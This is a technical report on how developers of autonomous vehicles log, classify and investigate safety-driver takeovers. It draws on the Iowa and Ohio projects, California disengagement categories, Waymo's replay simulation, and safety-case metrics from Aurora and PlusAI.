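File size does not reliably show whether a recording is complete. Carney lists 78.6 gigabytes for a Phase 1 drive whose recording someone stopped early by accident, which is in the middle of the range for that phase. The Phase 6 drive on which the Apollo recording stopped after about 12 minutes has 79.8 gigabytes, more than another drive with no reported data loss. Only the drive with no passenger video stands out, with 50.1 gigabytes. Mileage is also unreliable. The Phase 1 drive with the shortened recording is listed at the full 48 miles, and another is listed at 39 with no explanation.

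Message numbers work better for detecting lost messages. MCAP has an optional counter for each message, so if the count jumps from 4,812 to 4,871, the recorder missed 58 messages. But MCAP allows the recorder to assign the numbers itself, and then messages lost before they reach the recorder leave no gap in the count. The sender has to number the messages for those losses to show up.

Some recording gaps come from software settings. ROS 2, the current generation of ROS, can set its clock from messages sent by a simulator. If someone leaves this option on for a road test, the recorder writes nothing until the first of these messages arrives, which may never happen on a real vehicle.

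### Evidence of tampering

Developers may have to show a regulator or a court that nobody has altered a log. The tablet data that investigators relied on in Tempe would have been of little use as evidence if someone could have edited it unnoticed. Some laws also require a separate protected recorder.

MCAP files can contain checksums, short numbers calculated from the data. If a disk error changes part of a file, the checksum no longer matches. These checksums catch accidental changes but not deliberate ones, because anyone who edits the file can calculate a new checksum. A cryptographic hash makes it practically impossible to create a different file with the same hash, but it helps only if the original hash is stored where the editor can't change it. A developer could sign the hash on the vehicle and send it to an outside party right after the drive.

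The Iowa plan describes its checksums as "tamper-proofing", although they can only reveal tampering. The workstation calculates them after someone has removed the cartridge from the bus, so they can't reveal earlier changes. They also can't show that a log is complete, because a recording that stopped after 12 minutes still has a valid checksum.

The rest of the protection comes from limiting who can change the data and recording what they do. Iowa planned to log changes to the database's structure and keep its system logs for at least 90 days. A developer who expects questions about a drive a year later would need to keep the logs longer.

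### How long to keep the data, and who can see it

Cable and colleagues budgeted for five years of storage after the project, followed by deletion unless new funding arrived. A commercial developer could reasonably keep the small records, such as modes, positions, flags and versions, for much longer than the video, because they take up little space and years of them are needed to see whether a system is improving.

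Video raises the most obvious privacy concerns. The Iowa team decided not to blur riders' faces, partly because there was too much video and partly because other researchers might want to study facial expressions and attention. It restricted access instead:

| User | Access under the plan |
|---|---|
| Anyone | definitions and summary statistics |
| Registered | searches with up to two variables |
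| Approved | up to ten variables for two months, possibly with road video |
| Approved, with a signed agreement | raw logs and unblurred video |

Even the project's research and safety leads were not to see the riders' video. The University of Iowa has since opened the data portal to the public.

These rules protect riders better than people outside the bus. Pedestrians filmed by the forward camera signed no consent form, and approved users might see that video without the agreement required for video of riders' faces. Even so, the draft consent form told riders that their data would be available to researchers for five years and "cannot be removed", and that authorities could subpoena the video after a crash.

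Survey answers may identify people even after their names are removed. Phase 1 had 24 riders, and only one was over 84. Anyone who knew she took part could find her answers in a table that included age groups. Safety drivers are even easier to identify, since there were only two or three in each phase and their colleagues knew who drove when. Their answers, joined to the takeover log, amount to a performance review. Drivers who expect a manager to read their answers may be less willing to admit that they were uncomfortable or tired, so a developer should restrict access to the surveys more tightly than access to the log.

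NVIDIA's tool prompts the operator for their name before each recording and saves it in the same folder as the sensor data. Encryption is off by default, so anyone who stole a disk from a vehicle with that setting would get the name along with any video.

Privacy and tamper evidence can also conflict. If a rider withdraws and the developer deletes their video from a larger file, the file's checksum no longer matches, and the record of the whole drive looks altered. If each person's video is in a separate file with its own checksum, the developer can delete that file, record the deletion and leave the rest of the evidence intact.

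## Finding the cause of a disengagement

A database can show a takeover, a flag and the crew's note together, but someone still has to work out what went wrong. The note usually records what the crew saw, while the fault may lie in software they couldn't see and may have begun several seconds earlier.

It helps to record the trigger, the underlying fault, and any contributing conditions separately. The trigger is the event that led a person or the system to end automated driving. The underlying fault is the part of the system that did the wrong thing. Contributing conditions, such as speed or rain, made the fault more likely or more dangerous. Some takeovers have a trigger but no fault, as when a safety driver pulls over to let a line of cars pass.

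### A note that reads "pedestrian"

In this invented case, a test van is traveling at 35 miles per hour (15.6 meters per second) when a child steps into the road. The safety driver brakes to a stop, and the co-pilot presses a button marked "pedestrian". An engineer later lines up the records:

| Time (s) | Distance to child | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120.0 | 60 m | video | child steps off the curb |
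| 121.6 | 35 m | pedal sensor | brake pressed |
| 121.7 | 33 m | mode signal | automated to manual |
| 122.3 | 25 m | list of detected objects | child appears for the first time |
| 126.0 | 5 m | flag | "pedestrian" |

The fault is late detection, since the child was visible on video for 2.3 seconds before the software listed anyone there. The child crossing the road was the trigger, but an ADS has to cope with that. If the driver had waited, the van would have had 25 meters to stop, which requires braking at 4.9 meters per second squared if the brakes respond instantly. With a half-second delay, it requires about 7, which is close to the limit on dry pavement.

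Speed was a contributing condition. At 20 miles per hour, the van could have stopped in the same 25 meters with gentle braking of 1.6 meters per second squared. The developer could therefore lower the speed limit in the map while engineers work on the detector.

The distances are realistic. According to DriveOhio's *Ohio Rural Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Project Final Evaluation Report* (2024), vans running Apollo 5.5, which the Iowa bus also ran, detected adults at about 50 meters on a test track but children at only about 25.

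The same one-word note would fit several other faults:

| What the log shows | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The sensor data are on time, but the detection reaches other programs late | computing delay |
| The software lists the child early but expects the child to wait at the curb | prediction |
| The software expects the child to cross but plans to keep its speed | planning |
| The plan calls for braking, but the van doesn't slow down | control |
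| The van is already braking hard enough | none (a precautionary takeover) |

The engineer should work forward from the sensors to find the earliest stage that went wrong. A planner can't brake for a child who isn't on its list of detected objects, so blaming the planner would send the problem to the wrong team. If the child was detected late, the engineer should check the raw lidar data. The sensor may be in the wrong place if the data contain very few points on the child, as happened with the Ohio project's first car, but if there are plenty, the detection software is at fault.

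### The Ohio project

DriveOhio, part of the state's transportation department, ran two Ford Transit vans and a Chrysler Pacifica near Athens from mid-2023 to February 2024. Each carried a driver and two people who operated the computers and watched Dreamview, Apollo's display. The vehicles covered 3,822 miles, 68.3% of them automated, on three routes. The Blue Route (995 automated miles) passes through downtown Athens, the Red Route (1,032) is hilly and wooded, and the Green Route (585) has the least traffic.

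When a van's safety driver disengaged, a menu of reasons appeared in Dreamview. Apollo's original menu had three reasons, and the Transportation Research Center (TRC), which operated the vans, gradually expanded it to 14. Operators could also type a note. The software saved the time of the disengagement with the answer, so a late answer didn't cause the matching problem that late flags do. The Pacifica's crew, from Ohio University, spoke their reasons into a recorder and entered them afterward.

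The menu mixed different kinds of reasons. "Localization", meaning trouble working out the vehicle's own position, is a fault, while "Roundabout" is a place. The button for child pedestrians meant only that one was nearby. "Unknown" was officially defined as "System disengagements", so it recorded who or what ended the automation but not why.

TRC published these rates for the two vans, per 10 automated miles:

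| Reason | Blue | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 2.96 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Localization | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Other road users breaking rules | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Traffic lights | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Intersections | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Critical or out of scope | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Other | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Unknown | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.55 |
| **Total** | **9.47** | **3.87** | **4.54** |

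The totals are higher than the true disengagement rate. Multiplying them by the vans' automated miles gives about 1,100 disengagements, but DriveOhio counts only 726 for all three vehicles. TRC counted a disengagement once for each of its reasons, which probably explains much of the difference.

The rate of object detection disengagements is highest where there are the most cars and pedestrians, as one would expect. Localization disengagements are harder to explain. The Red Route had more of them than the Blue Route, but slightly fewer per automated mile. TRC suggested that hills, ravines and poor cellular coverage were responsible for the higher total, but the vans also drove more automated miles there. Positioning was still worse on the Red Route. With the receiver's original settings, its estimated error exceeded half a meter in 9.3% of measurements there, compared with 3.0% on the Blue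 Route. The crews drove about half of their Red Route miles by hand, perhaps including the stretches with the worst positioning. They also used the "Localization" button whenever a van veered off course, which can happen for reasons other than poor positioning.

TRC reread the typed notes for events marked "Other" and "Unknown" and sorted the events again. Many were failed attempts to restart the automation. A driver would try to re-engage before Apollo was ready, and the log would record the attempt as another disengagement. TRC also added a "control" category for vehicles that steered or changed speed badly even though localization was working, for example by taking a turn too wide. After this, 229 events still had no assigned reason.

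Students at Youngstown State University instead tagged 502 disengagements, mostly from the Pacifica, with features of the surroundings. They tagged 29% with an intersection, 20% with a downtown street and 33% with "other/unknown", and many disengagements had more than one tag. These features are contributing conditions at most. Without knowing how many intersections the Pacifica crossed with no disengagement, nobody can tell whether intersections made a disengagement more likely.

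### Twelve disengagements in half an hour

DriveOhio lists every disengagement from one van's run on the Red Route on September 19, 2023. The last column below is an interpretation of the crew's notes.

| Time (p.m.) | Crew's note | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 4:11:35 | oscillation | the van's steering |
| 4:16:41 | oscillation | the van's steering |
| 4:25:28 | over the centerline on a right-hand curve | the van's steering |
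| 4:26:02 | oncoming traffic hugging the center | other traffic |
| 4:26:43 | tug on the wheel | the van's steering |
| 4:28:15 | over the white line | the van's steering |
| 4:33:46 | oscillation | the van's steering |
| 4:36:02 | traffic stopped at the side of the road | other traffic |
| 4:36:53 | traffic approaching quickly from behind | other traffic |
| 4:38:37 | blank | unknown |
| 4:39:45 | exiting without anchor | unclear |
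| 4:40:01 | exiting without anchor | unclear |

None of the notes identifies an underlying fault, but the six steering problems may share one. In August, TRC had noticed the vans wandering from the lane center on curves while their computers ran at full capacity. Rebuilding the Apollo software cut the load to about 60%, and the vans drove more reliably. TRC made rebuilding the software a routine step on September 20, the day after this run.

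An overloaded computer is therefore a plausible cause, but so is poor positioning. TRC later traced sudden steering jerks to positioning errors and the lack of a limit on how fast the software could turn the wheel. An engineer would compare the computer's load and the estimated position error at each of the six times to choose between these explanations.

The engineer should also check the notes against measurements. Wang and Zhou, for example, selected takeovers for review if the car was more than 0.85 meters from the lane center within three seconds of the disengagement. A similar check at 4:26:02 could show whether the oncoming traffic was the problem. The van had crossed the centerline 34 seconds earlier, so it may have been too close to it again.

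The disengagement involving a vehicle approaching from behind may not point to any fault, because the vans kept to the speed limit and local drivers often didn't. The last two disengagements were 16 seconds apart and recorded in the same words, so they may be one problem with a failed restart in between. The run could therefore have had far fewer than twelve separate problems.

The list omits a radar fault. TRC's record of software changes shows that this van's radar did not work on any deployment before December 12, 2023. The effect is unclear because the vans relied mainly on lidar to detect objects, but the crew did not mention the fault in their notes for this run.

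### Why the Ohio totals differ

Publicity for the project lists 331 trips, more than 5,000 miles and nearly 3,000 automated miles. The mileage seems to include an earlier deployment near Marysville, where a Ford Fusion running Autoware covered 1,233.5 miles. With the 3,822 miles from Athens, the total is 5,055. The automated miles from both deployments also add up to nearly 3,000, with about 310 from Marysville and 2,611 from Athens. But the 331 trips were all in Athens and don't include the Fusion's 277.

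The publicity also states that about 75% of trips had a disengagement. That figure is 246 of 331 trips, but the 331 include 82 on which the crew never switched the automation on. Of the 249 trips with any automated driving, 99% had a disengagement.

TRC lists 1,414 manual miles for the two vans, but DriveOhio's total for all three vehicles is only 1,210, so the two figures must cover different sets of runs.

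### The Department of Transportation's categories

The reasons given for disengagements in Ohio came from two crews with a shared purpose. Comparing companies is harder because each describes disengagements in its own way. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) presents a common set of categories, developed for the US Department of Transportation using the reports that companies filed in California for 2022 and 2023.

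Companies reused the same sentences so often that only about 4% of the descriptions in the 14,778 reports were distinct. The researchers read each distinct description, assigned it to one of seven categories and one of 38 narrower attributes, and counted how many reports used it.

| Category | Example | 2022 reports | 2023 reports | 2023 distinct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | the map doesn't match the road | 11% | 6% | 3% |
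| Perception | a missed object | 21% | 13% | 12% |
| Prediction | a wrong guess about another road user's path | 19% | 31% | 11% |
| Planning | failure to yield | 29% | 8% | 18% |
| Control | poor lane keeping | 7% | 17% | 28% |
| System | a hardware failure | 12% | 24% | 18% |
| Outside the ADS | another driver's illegal maneuver | 2% | 1% | 6% |

Over the two years combined, prediction accounted for 24% of the reports that gave a cause, planning for 21%, perception and system for 17% each, control for 11%, localization for 9%, and factors outside the ADS for 1%. Khan and colleagues caution that most of these are descriptions of what the system did badly rather than root causes.

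The high figure for prediction comes almost entirely from Apple, which filed 73% of all reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. Prediction accounted for 25% of Apple's reports in 2022 and 60% in 2023, so Apple filed about 3,400 of the 3,514 prediction reports from all companies. Without Apple, prediction's share falls from 24% to roughly 2%, so the overall figure is not evidence that prediction was the industry's main weakness.

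### How the categories have changed

Favarò and colleagues (2018) studied California's disengagement reports up to January 2017. According to Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, they criticized the wording of the state's rules for making the data less clear. Banerjee and colleagues (2018) analyzed failures in over a million miles of field data.

According to Khan and colleagues, Boggs and colleagues (2020) analyzed only 5,731 of the 159,840 disengagements they started with. They removed about 147,000 from two companies, largely because the companies described every disengagement by a human as "operator takeover". Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, kept "operator takeover" as a category, and it was their largest, at 38.6%. The term identifies who initiated the disengagement but not why. The middle column below shows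 the other shares recalculated without it.

| Category | 2014–2018 (Boggs) | 2019–2022 (Kohanpour) | 2022–2023 (Khan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 35% | 28% | 21% |
| Prediction | no category | no category | 24% |
| Perception | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Control | 7% | 26% | 11% |
| Hardware, software or system | 26% | 4% | 17% |
| Localization | no category | no category | 9% |
| Environment and other road users | 12% | 26% | 1% |

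The drop from 26% to 1% in the last row is too large to reflect a change in the roads, especially since both studies include 2022. The studies define their categories differently. If a car misjudges where a cyclist is going, one coder may choose "other road users" because a cyclist was involved, while Khan and colleagues would choose "prediction". The mix of companies also changed.

Some researchers instead ask whether anything broke. Khan and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Fu and colleagues, who attributed 69% of disengagements in the 2021 reports to limits in what the system could do and 14% to malfunctions. Another 9% were unclear, and in 8% the ADS had correctly switched itself off. The distinction is useful because repairs won't help a detector that works as designed but can't recognize a child at 50 meters.

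### Where the categories fail

Company wording can mislead software even more easily than it misleads people. Ward used a program to group the 2023 descriptions by the words they contained. In two of the eight groups, "pedal", "pressed" and "velocity" are among the most common words. These words describe how the driver took over and reveal little about why.

Ward labeled another group as system failures in conditions such as bad weather, but this label is doubtful. The program discarded some words before grouping the descriptions, and in Ward's example it dropped "non-inclement" from a phrase about good weather but kept "weather". Khan and colleagues also found no description from those years that clearly gave weather as a cause.

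Many disengagements also have more than one cause. In Ward's largest group, 1,926 reports listed incorrect predictions that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. Most are probably Apple's, since Apple filed about 1,900 prediction reports that year. Khan and colleagues classify such cases as prediction errors, while Ward emphasizes poor motion planning. Both readings are reasonable, but a single-choice category forces coders to pick one. A better database would let an engineer enter several faults in order, with the evidence for each.

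Coders may also disagree about the same sentence. Khan and colleagues publish no measure of agreement between human coders, but their tests of language models provide indirect evidence. They gave Google's Gemini Pro up to 40 similar examples from 2022 and asked it to categorize each description from 2023. Its labels matched the human labels for 95% of reports but only 74% of distinct descriptions. The figure for reports is higher because a correct label for one frequently repeated description counts hundreds of times. Two older machine-learning methods matched 35% and 53% of reports.

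Some of the mismatches may not be model errors. The model sometimes assigned "control" or "other road users" where people had chosen planning or prediction, and the researchers suspect that the categories overlap or that the human coders were inconsistent. Two people should therefore label the same sample independently before anyone relies on a model's accuracy score.

### Working from the recording

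A full recording contains much more evidence than a one-sentence description, but it doesn't settle every disagreement about the cause. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, used language-model agents to investigate 12 past incidents involving Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Each investigation began with a short, often vague ticket and a recording of several gigabytes.

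The time on a ticket could be several minutes late because people often wrote it after the truck had stopped. The system therefore searched the log for the last moment of normal operation and the first error, and built a timeline around them. Several agents then looked for causes separately, using different methods. Only one saw the theory of the person who had reported the problem, so a wrong guess couldn't mislead the rest.

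The system included the faulty file in its top three explanations in 10 of the 12 cases, compared with eight for a single agent. Its median cost per incident was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. In one case, the single agent followed a misleading theory from the ticket. In another, only the agent that had seen the reporter's theory got the explanation fully right. A developer investigating takeovers could similarly give the crew's notes to one analyst and have a second work without them.

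Two experts who knew the eventual fix judged the explanations. One accepted at least one of the top three in nine cases and the other in four, all of them among the same nine. They therefore agreed on seven cases out of 12, or 58%. Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.58, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Given how often each expert said yes, *p*ₑ is (9/12 × 4/12) + (3/12 × 8/12), or 0.42. Kappa is then about 0.29, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Twelve cases are too few for a precise estimate, but 0.29 is weak agreement for experts who already knew the answer.

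*DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 2,843 robotaxi disengagements from Beijing and Guangzhou without using written explanations. Its program looks back from the takeover and checks whether each nearby road user moved in a way that was rare in the driving software's training data. For each road user, it generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead. If the actual position has a probability below 0.01%, the program classes the movement as unfamiliar, and it takes the earliest unfamiliar movement as the start of the cause. In one example, a pedestrian who seemed likely to yield sped up instead.

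If the program finds nothing unfamiliar, it treats the takeover as casual and leaves it out of training. It correctly found no cause in 92.5% of 2,400 moments of normal driving, which the researchers used in place of casual takeovers. But it would probably also find no cause in the invented case of the child, because the child crossed the road in an ordinary way and the van detected the child too late. A developer using this method would need a separate check for detection faults before discarding a takeover as casual.

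Software can also propose its own categories. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes a test on 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses by human drivers. The researchers used these videos because they had no public failure logs from autonomous vehicles. The program found groups such as rear-end collisions and unsafe cut-ins. These groups could help a developer sort triggers, but finding the fault would still require the vehicle's internal data.

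## How developers replay takeovers and use them to fix the software

After finding the cause of a takeover, developers use replay simulation to estimate how the event would have ended if the safety driver hadn't intervened. They start a simulation from the logged data and let the driving software continue. The results help them decide which faults to fix first, and some developers have also used them to count the collisions their safety drivers prevented.

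### How a replay works

Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, has published a detailed account of the method. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe these steps:

1. Restore the scene. Engineers load the vehicle's position, orientation, speed and acceleration from just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data.
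2. Remove the human's braking and steering.
3. Let the software drive a simulated vehicle for a few seconds.
4. Check whether the simulated vehicle overlaps with anyone's recorded path. If it does, replace that path with a model of how the person would have reacted.
5. If the two still touch, estimate the severity from what the vehicle hit, the speed and the angle.

Developers need to choose a replay's starting point carefully. In the invented log from earlier, the driver pressed the brake 0.2 seconds before the mode changed, so a replay that started at the mode change would include some human braking.

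Engineers have to model how other road users would react to the software, because in the recording they were responding to a human driver. In Waymo's models, a person reacts after a delay when something unexpected happens and can't brake or swerve harder than real people do. Waymo calibrated the models with data from real collisions and near misses, and uses separate models for heavy trucks, pedestrians and cyclists.

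Schwall and colleagues rate severity using four classes from ISO 26262, an international standard for vehicle electronics. The classes run from S0, where nobody is likely to be hurt, to S3, where critical injuries are possible. A collision reaches S1 if it has at least a 10% chance of causing a minor injury.

### A braking example

In this invented case, a test car is traveling at 15 meters per second (34 miles per hour) when its software mistakes a cloud of steam for an obstacle and starts to brake. The safety driver presses the accelerator, and the car continues. A second car following 15 meters behind never has to slow down.

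In the replay, the test car brakes to a stop at 6 meters per second squared. If the second car keeps to its recorded path, it hits the test car at 30 miles per hour, but a real driver would have seen the brake lights. Suppose that driver also brakes at 6 meters per second squared, after a reaction time of *τ* seconds. Both cars need the same distance to stop once they brake, so the gap shrinks only by the 15*τ* meters the second car travels before braking. The second car hits the test car if *τ* is more than one second.

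| Driver behind | Closing speed at impact | Change in each car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| brakes after 0.8 s | no impact (stops 3 m short) | none |
| brakes after 1.2 s | 13 mph | about 7 mph |
| brakes after 1.5 s | 20 mph | about 10 mph |
| never brakes | 30 mph | about 15 mph |

The last column assumes that the cars weigh the same and don't bounce apart. Schwall and colleagues expect front airbags to deploy when a car's speed changes by at least 10 miles per hour. Adding 0.7 seconds to the assumed reaction time therefore turns a harmless event into a crash that could set off the airbags. The log can't show which reaction time is right, because the driver behind never had to brake.

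### Google's and Waymo's simulated collisions

Google's simulations for its first California report found that 13 of 69 takeovers (19%) would have ended in a collision. Waymo's later study found no simulated contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. Most of that difference comes from what each company counted. Google's 69 cases included only takeovers that mattered for safety, while Waymo replayed every disengagement, and only a tiny fraction of those were related to safety.

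Waymo's data cover 6.1 million automated miles with a safety driver around Phoenix in 2019, plus 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. Schwall and colleagues list 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated, including very minor ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car. In two of the simulated cases, a real collision also happened after the safety driver took over, but the simulated one was worse.

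| Type of contact | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, as when paths cross at an intersection | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Another vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist running into the stopped car | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **18** | **29** |

Safety drivers can often brake for a car that pulls out in front of them, but they can do little about being hit from behind while waiting at a red light. Their takeovers therefore prevented most of the angled collisions, which appear only in the replays. Five of the eight contacts severe enough to deploy an airbag were simulated. Someone who saw only the real contacts would conclude that being hit from behind was almost the only danger.

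None of the 47 reached S2 or S3. Schwall and colleagues caution that 6.1 million miles is too few to estimate how often such severe collisions would happen.

These results describe software from 2019, and Waymo has since published more about its method than about its simulated totals. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out Waymo's twelve criteria for releasing new software. One is a predicted collision rate per million miles, which combines real and simulated collisions and near misses. Waymo compares this rate with a human benchmark at each level of severity. The paper does not give the targets or the results.

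### Objections to replay simulation

The simulated people may be too good at avoiding collisions. The 2020 study used models that produce a single reaction to each situation, which can bias the total number of collisions. Suppose there are ten events like the one with the steam, and 30% of real drivers would collide because they took more than a second to brake. The expected number of collisions is three, but a model that always brakes after 0.8 seconds produces none. Running each replay many times with different reaction times would avoid this. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that option but chose the simpler models for transparency.

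Waymo did not always assume that other people would react to avoid a crash. In the simulated head-on collision, a car was coming the wrong way late at night. Waymo assumed the other driver was impaired or exhausted and would not react, so in the simulation the car hit the stopped Waymo car at 29 miles per hour.

A developer that runs its own replays is judging its own driving software, using a simulator and models of other road users that it also wrote. Waymo's reaction models are proprietary. Waymo partly addressed this problem in 2020 by describing all the contacts and diagramming the most serious, so that readers could question its judgment. In four simulated collisions, for example, the Waymo car was slowing for a right turn with its signal on when another car tried to pass on the right. Schwall and colleagues stress the other driver's behavior, but a reader might reply that a careful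 driver checks for passing cars before turning.

At Waymo, the people who write the argument that the vehicle is safe are independent of those who run the tests, and another reviewer checks for bias, but all of them work for Waymo. The results would be more convincing if an outside laboratory reran a sample of the replays. California's rules at least do not let a developer omit a report because its simulation ended harmlessly.

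The same concern applies to simulations that don't start from a takeover. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes how the self-driving truck company recreated fatal crashes on its route between Dallas and Houston. Its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash in 29 of them, and it prevented all of these in simulation. Outsiders would need the simulator and its assumptions to check that result.

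A sensor recording shows the road from where the vehicle actually was, which causes a more technical problem when developers change the software. If a new version brakes two seconds earlier, the simulated vehicle is soon in a different position, and the recorded lidar points no longer match what its sensors would have measured. Even the original software has this problem after the takeover, which is one reason to simulate only a few seconds.

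Schwall and colleagues replayed the disengagements with the software version that was on the vehicle at the time. A newer version would have made the results look too good, because engineers had already used the 2019 disengagements to improve it. Simulated braking also has to match the real vehicle's, which Waymo checks on a closed course (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*).

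### From takeover to release

A developer might replay the takeover of the invented van from the previous section, which was traveling at 35 miles per hour when it detected a child only 25 meters ahead. The developer first has to pick this event out of a long list. At Aurora, safety drivers flag events that engineers could learn from, the software flags others automatically, and every takeover gets a flag. Someone then has to merge duplicates and set aside takeovers not caused by a fault. If the replay uses a half-second delay and braking at 6 meters per second squared, the van hits the child at about 14 miles per hour.

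The bug deserves a high severity rating even if the replay ends with the van stopping just in time. Waymo rates each bug by its worst plausible outcome, and also considers its cause, its novelty and its effect on the rest of the system. On a wet road, or with the child a few meters closer, the van would have hit the child at a much higher speed.

The bug then goes to the team responsible for detection. At Waymo, a risk that is still above "very low" after steps to reduce it becomes an "escalated issue", which has a deadline and needs review and approval.

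After changing the detector, the team needs a regression test to check that the fault is gone and doesn't return in later versions. Aurora builds some of these tests from real recordings. People label each object in the recordings so that engineers can check whether new software detects it. For the van, the test could require the software to detect the child at least 50 meters away, which leaves room to stop at a gentle 3 meters per second squared. The detector doesn't steer or brake, so the recorded data still match what the sensors would have captured with the new version.

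A test of the whole system is harder to build because the improved van would brake earlier, so the simulator would have to generate new sensor data. Engineers should also vary the child's height, speed and distance, or the detector may work only for this child. Finally, they should run the new version on older events, because a more sensitive detector might find the child sooner but also brake for steam.

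Before Waymo releases new software, the person in charge of each test method reports on the results, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can also approve a version with limits, such as no driving in dense fog, a gradual rollout or a cap on the fleet's mileage. Favarò and colleagues describe the decision as a judgment across all twelve criteria, with no fixed ranking, although a single event has blocked a release.

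Aurora's Safety Review Board, also made up of senior leaders, can accept a known risk or ask for more work before it approves a release. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a vehicle is ready, so other companies may decide differently.

### Safety cases and performance indicators

Fixing the problems behind individual takeovers doesn't establish that a vehicle is safe without a driver. To argue that it is, many developers write a safety case, which breaks the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a certain use into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

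To close a claim, Aurora staff first define what evidence would be enough and then collect it. A safety case lead reviews the evidence and can demand more, according to Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations*.

One takeover can support one claim and weaken another. Aurora has separate safety cases for trucks with and without a safety driver. If a safety driver quickly takes over from a truck drifting out of its lane, the takeover supports the claim that trained drivers can control the truck during tests, but counts against the claim that the truck would be safe with nobody aboard.

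UL 4600, a standard for the safety of autonomous vehicles, requires safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines one as a measured value with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. When the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the developer has to correct the safety case. A takeover count with no threshold is therefore not a safety performance indicator.

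For the van, the claim could be that it detects children in time to stop. The indicator could be the share of encounters in which it first detects a child at less than 50 meters, with a threshold of one in 1,000. Unlike a takeover count, the indicator would include encounters in which the safety driver did not take over, provided that someone reviews the recordings for children the software missed.

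For rare events, one incident may not be enough to disprove a claim. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometers. If a fleet's true rate exactly matches that budget, it has about a 10% chance of at least one incident in its first 10 million kilometers, but only about a 0.5% chance of two or more. A second incident within that distance would therefore be a strong reason to doubt the claim.

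Aurora uses the term more loosely, for measures that can signal higher risk, such as the rate of hard braking. A single hard stop may have prevented a crash, but a rise above the usual rate leads to an investigation.

Developers set their own thresholds under UL 4600. UL, its publisher, notes that the standard contains no pass/fail criteria and does not define an acceptable level of risk, so two companies can both follow it and tolerate very different numbers of late detections.

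### What developers report instead of disengagements

In a post about measuring progress in 2020, Aurora argued that disengagement rates mean little because the industry has no clear definition of a disengagement and developers keep moving to harder roads. It later chose to measure the share of trips that need no on-site help, which is closer to what trucking customers care about.

Aurora's *4Q24 Shareholder Letter* defines its Autonomy Performance Indicator as a percentage of the miles driven on its first commercial route under conditions like those of the planned service. Three kinds of miles count toward it:

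- miles with no support from a safety driver or anyone else on site
- automated miles with remote help
- miles with on-site support that Aurora later judges unnecessary, partly by using simulation

A load scores 100% if all its miles count. In the last quarter of 2024, 88% of loads scored 100%, but that figure excludes two weeks of poorer performance before Aurora fixed a problem. The share was 95% in the first quarter of 2025, according to Aurora's *1Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025). Aurora never expected every load to reach 100%, because some problems, such as a blown tire, require someone to come out and fix them.

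PlusAI, another developer of self-driving trucks, publishes three measures every six months. PlusAI (2025) defined them as follows:

- Safety case readiness is how complete the safety case is.
- Autonomous miles percentage is the share of a route's distance that the truck drives without intervention from a safety driver or remote operator.
- Remote assistance free trips is the share of automated trips without any such intervention.

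The latest figures come from PlusAI (2026):

| Period | Safety case readiness | Autonomous miles | Trips without assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | 75% | 97% | 69% |
| First half of 2025 | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| Second half of 2025 | 90.1% | 99.2% | 79% |
| First half of 2026 | 93.4% | 99.8% | 85.2% |

The share of miles that were not autonomous fell from about 3% to 0.2%, while the share of trips with an intervention fell only by about half, from 31% to 14.8%. Interventions had probably become much shorter, so the mileage figure made the remaining problems look smaller than they were. PlusAI wants complete safety case readiness and more than 90% of trips without assistance before it launches in 2027.

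Safety case readiness measures how much of the work on the safety case is finished, not how likely the truck is to crash. The last few percent may include the hardest claims. Aurora's equivalent, the Autonomy Readiness Measure, was at 97% in October 2024, and the company still would not remove its safety drivers until the safety case was closed.

A hypothetical set of ten 200-mile truck trips shows how much the definitions matter. The truck completes the first seven without help. On the eighth, it stops and a remote operator tells it how to get around a closed lane. On the ninth, the safety driver drives five miles through a work zone that the software can't handle. On the tenth, the safety driver takes over for one mile, but after running a simulation, the developer decides that the truck would have coped.

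| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Disengagements | 2 |
| Aurora, miles that count | 99.75% |
| Aurora, loads at 100% | 90% |
| PlusAI, autonomous miles | 99.7% |
| PlusAI, trips without assistance (2025 definition) | 70% |
| PlusAI, trips without assistance (2026 wording) | 90% |

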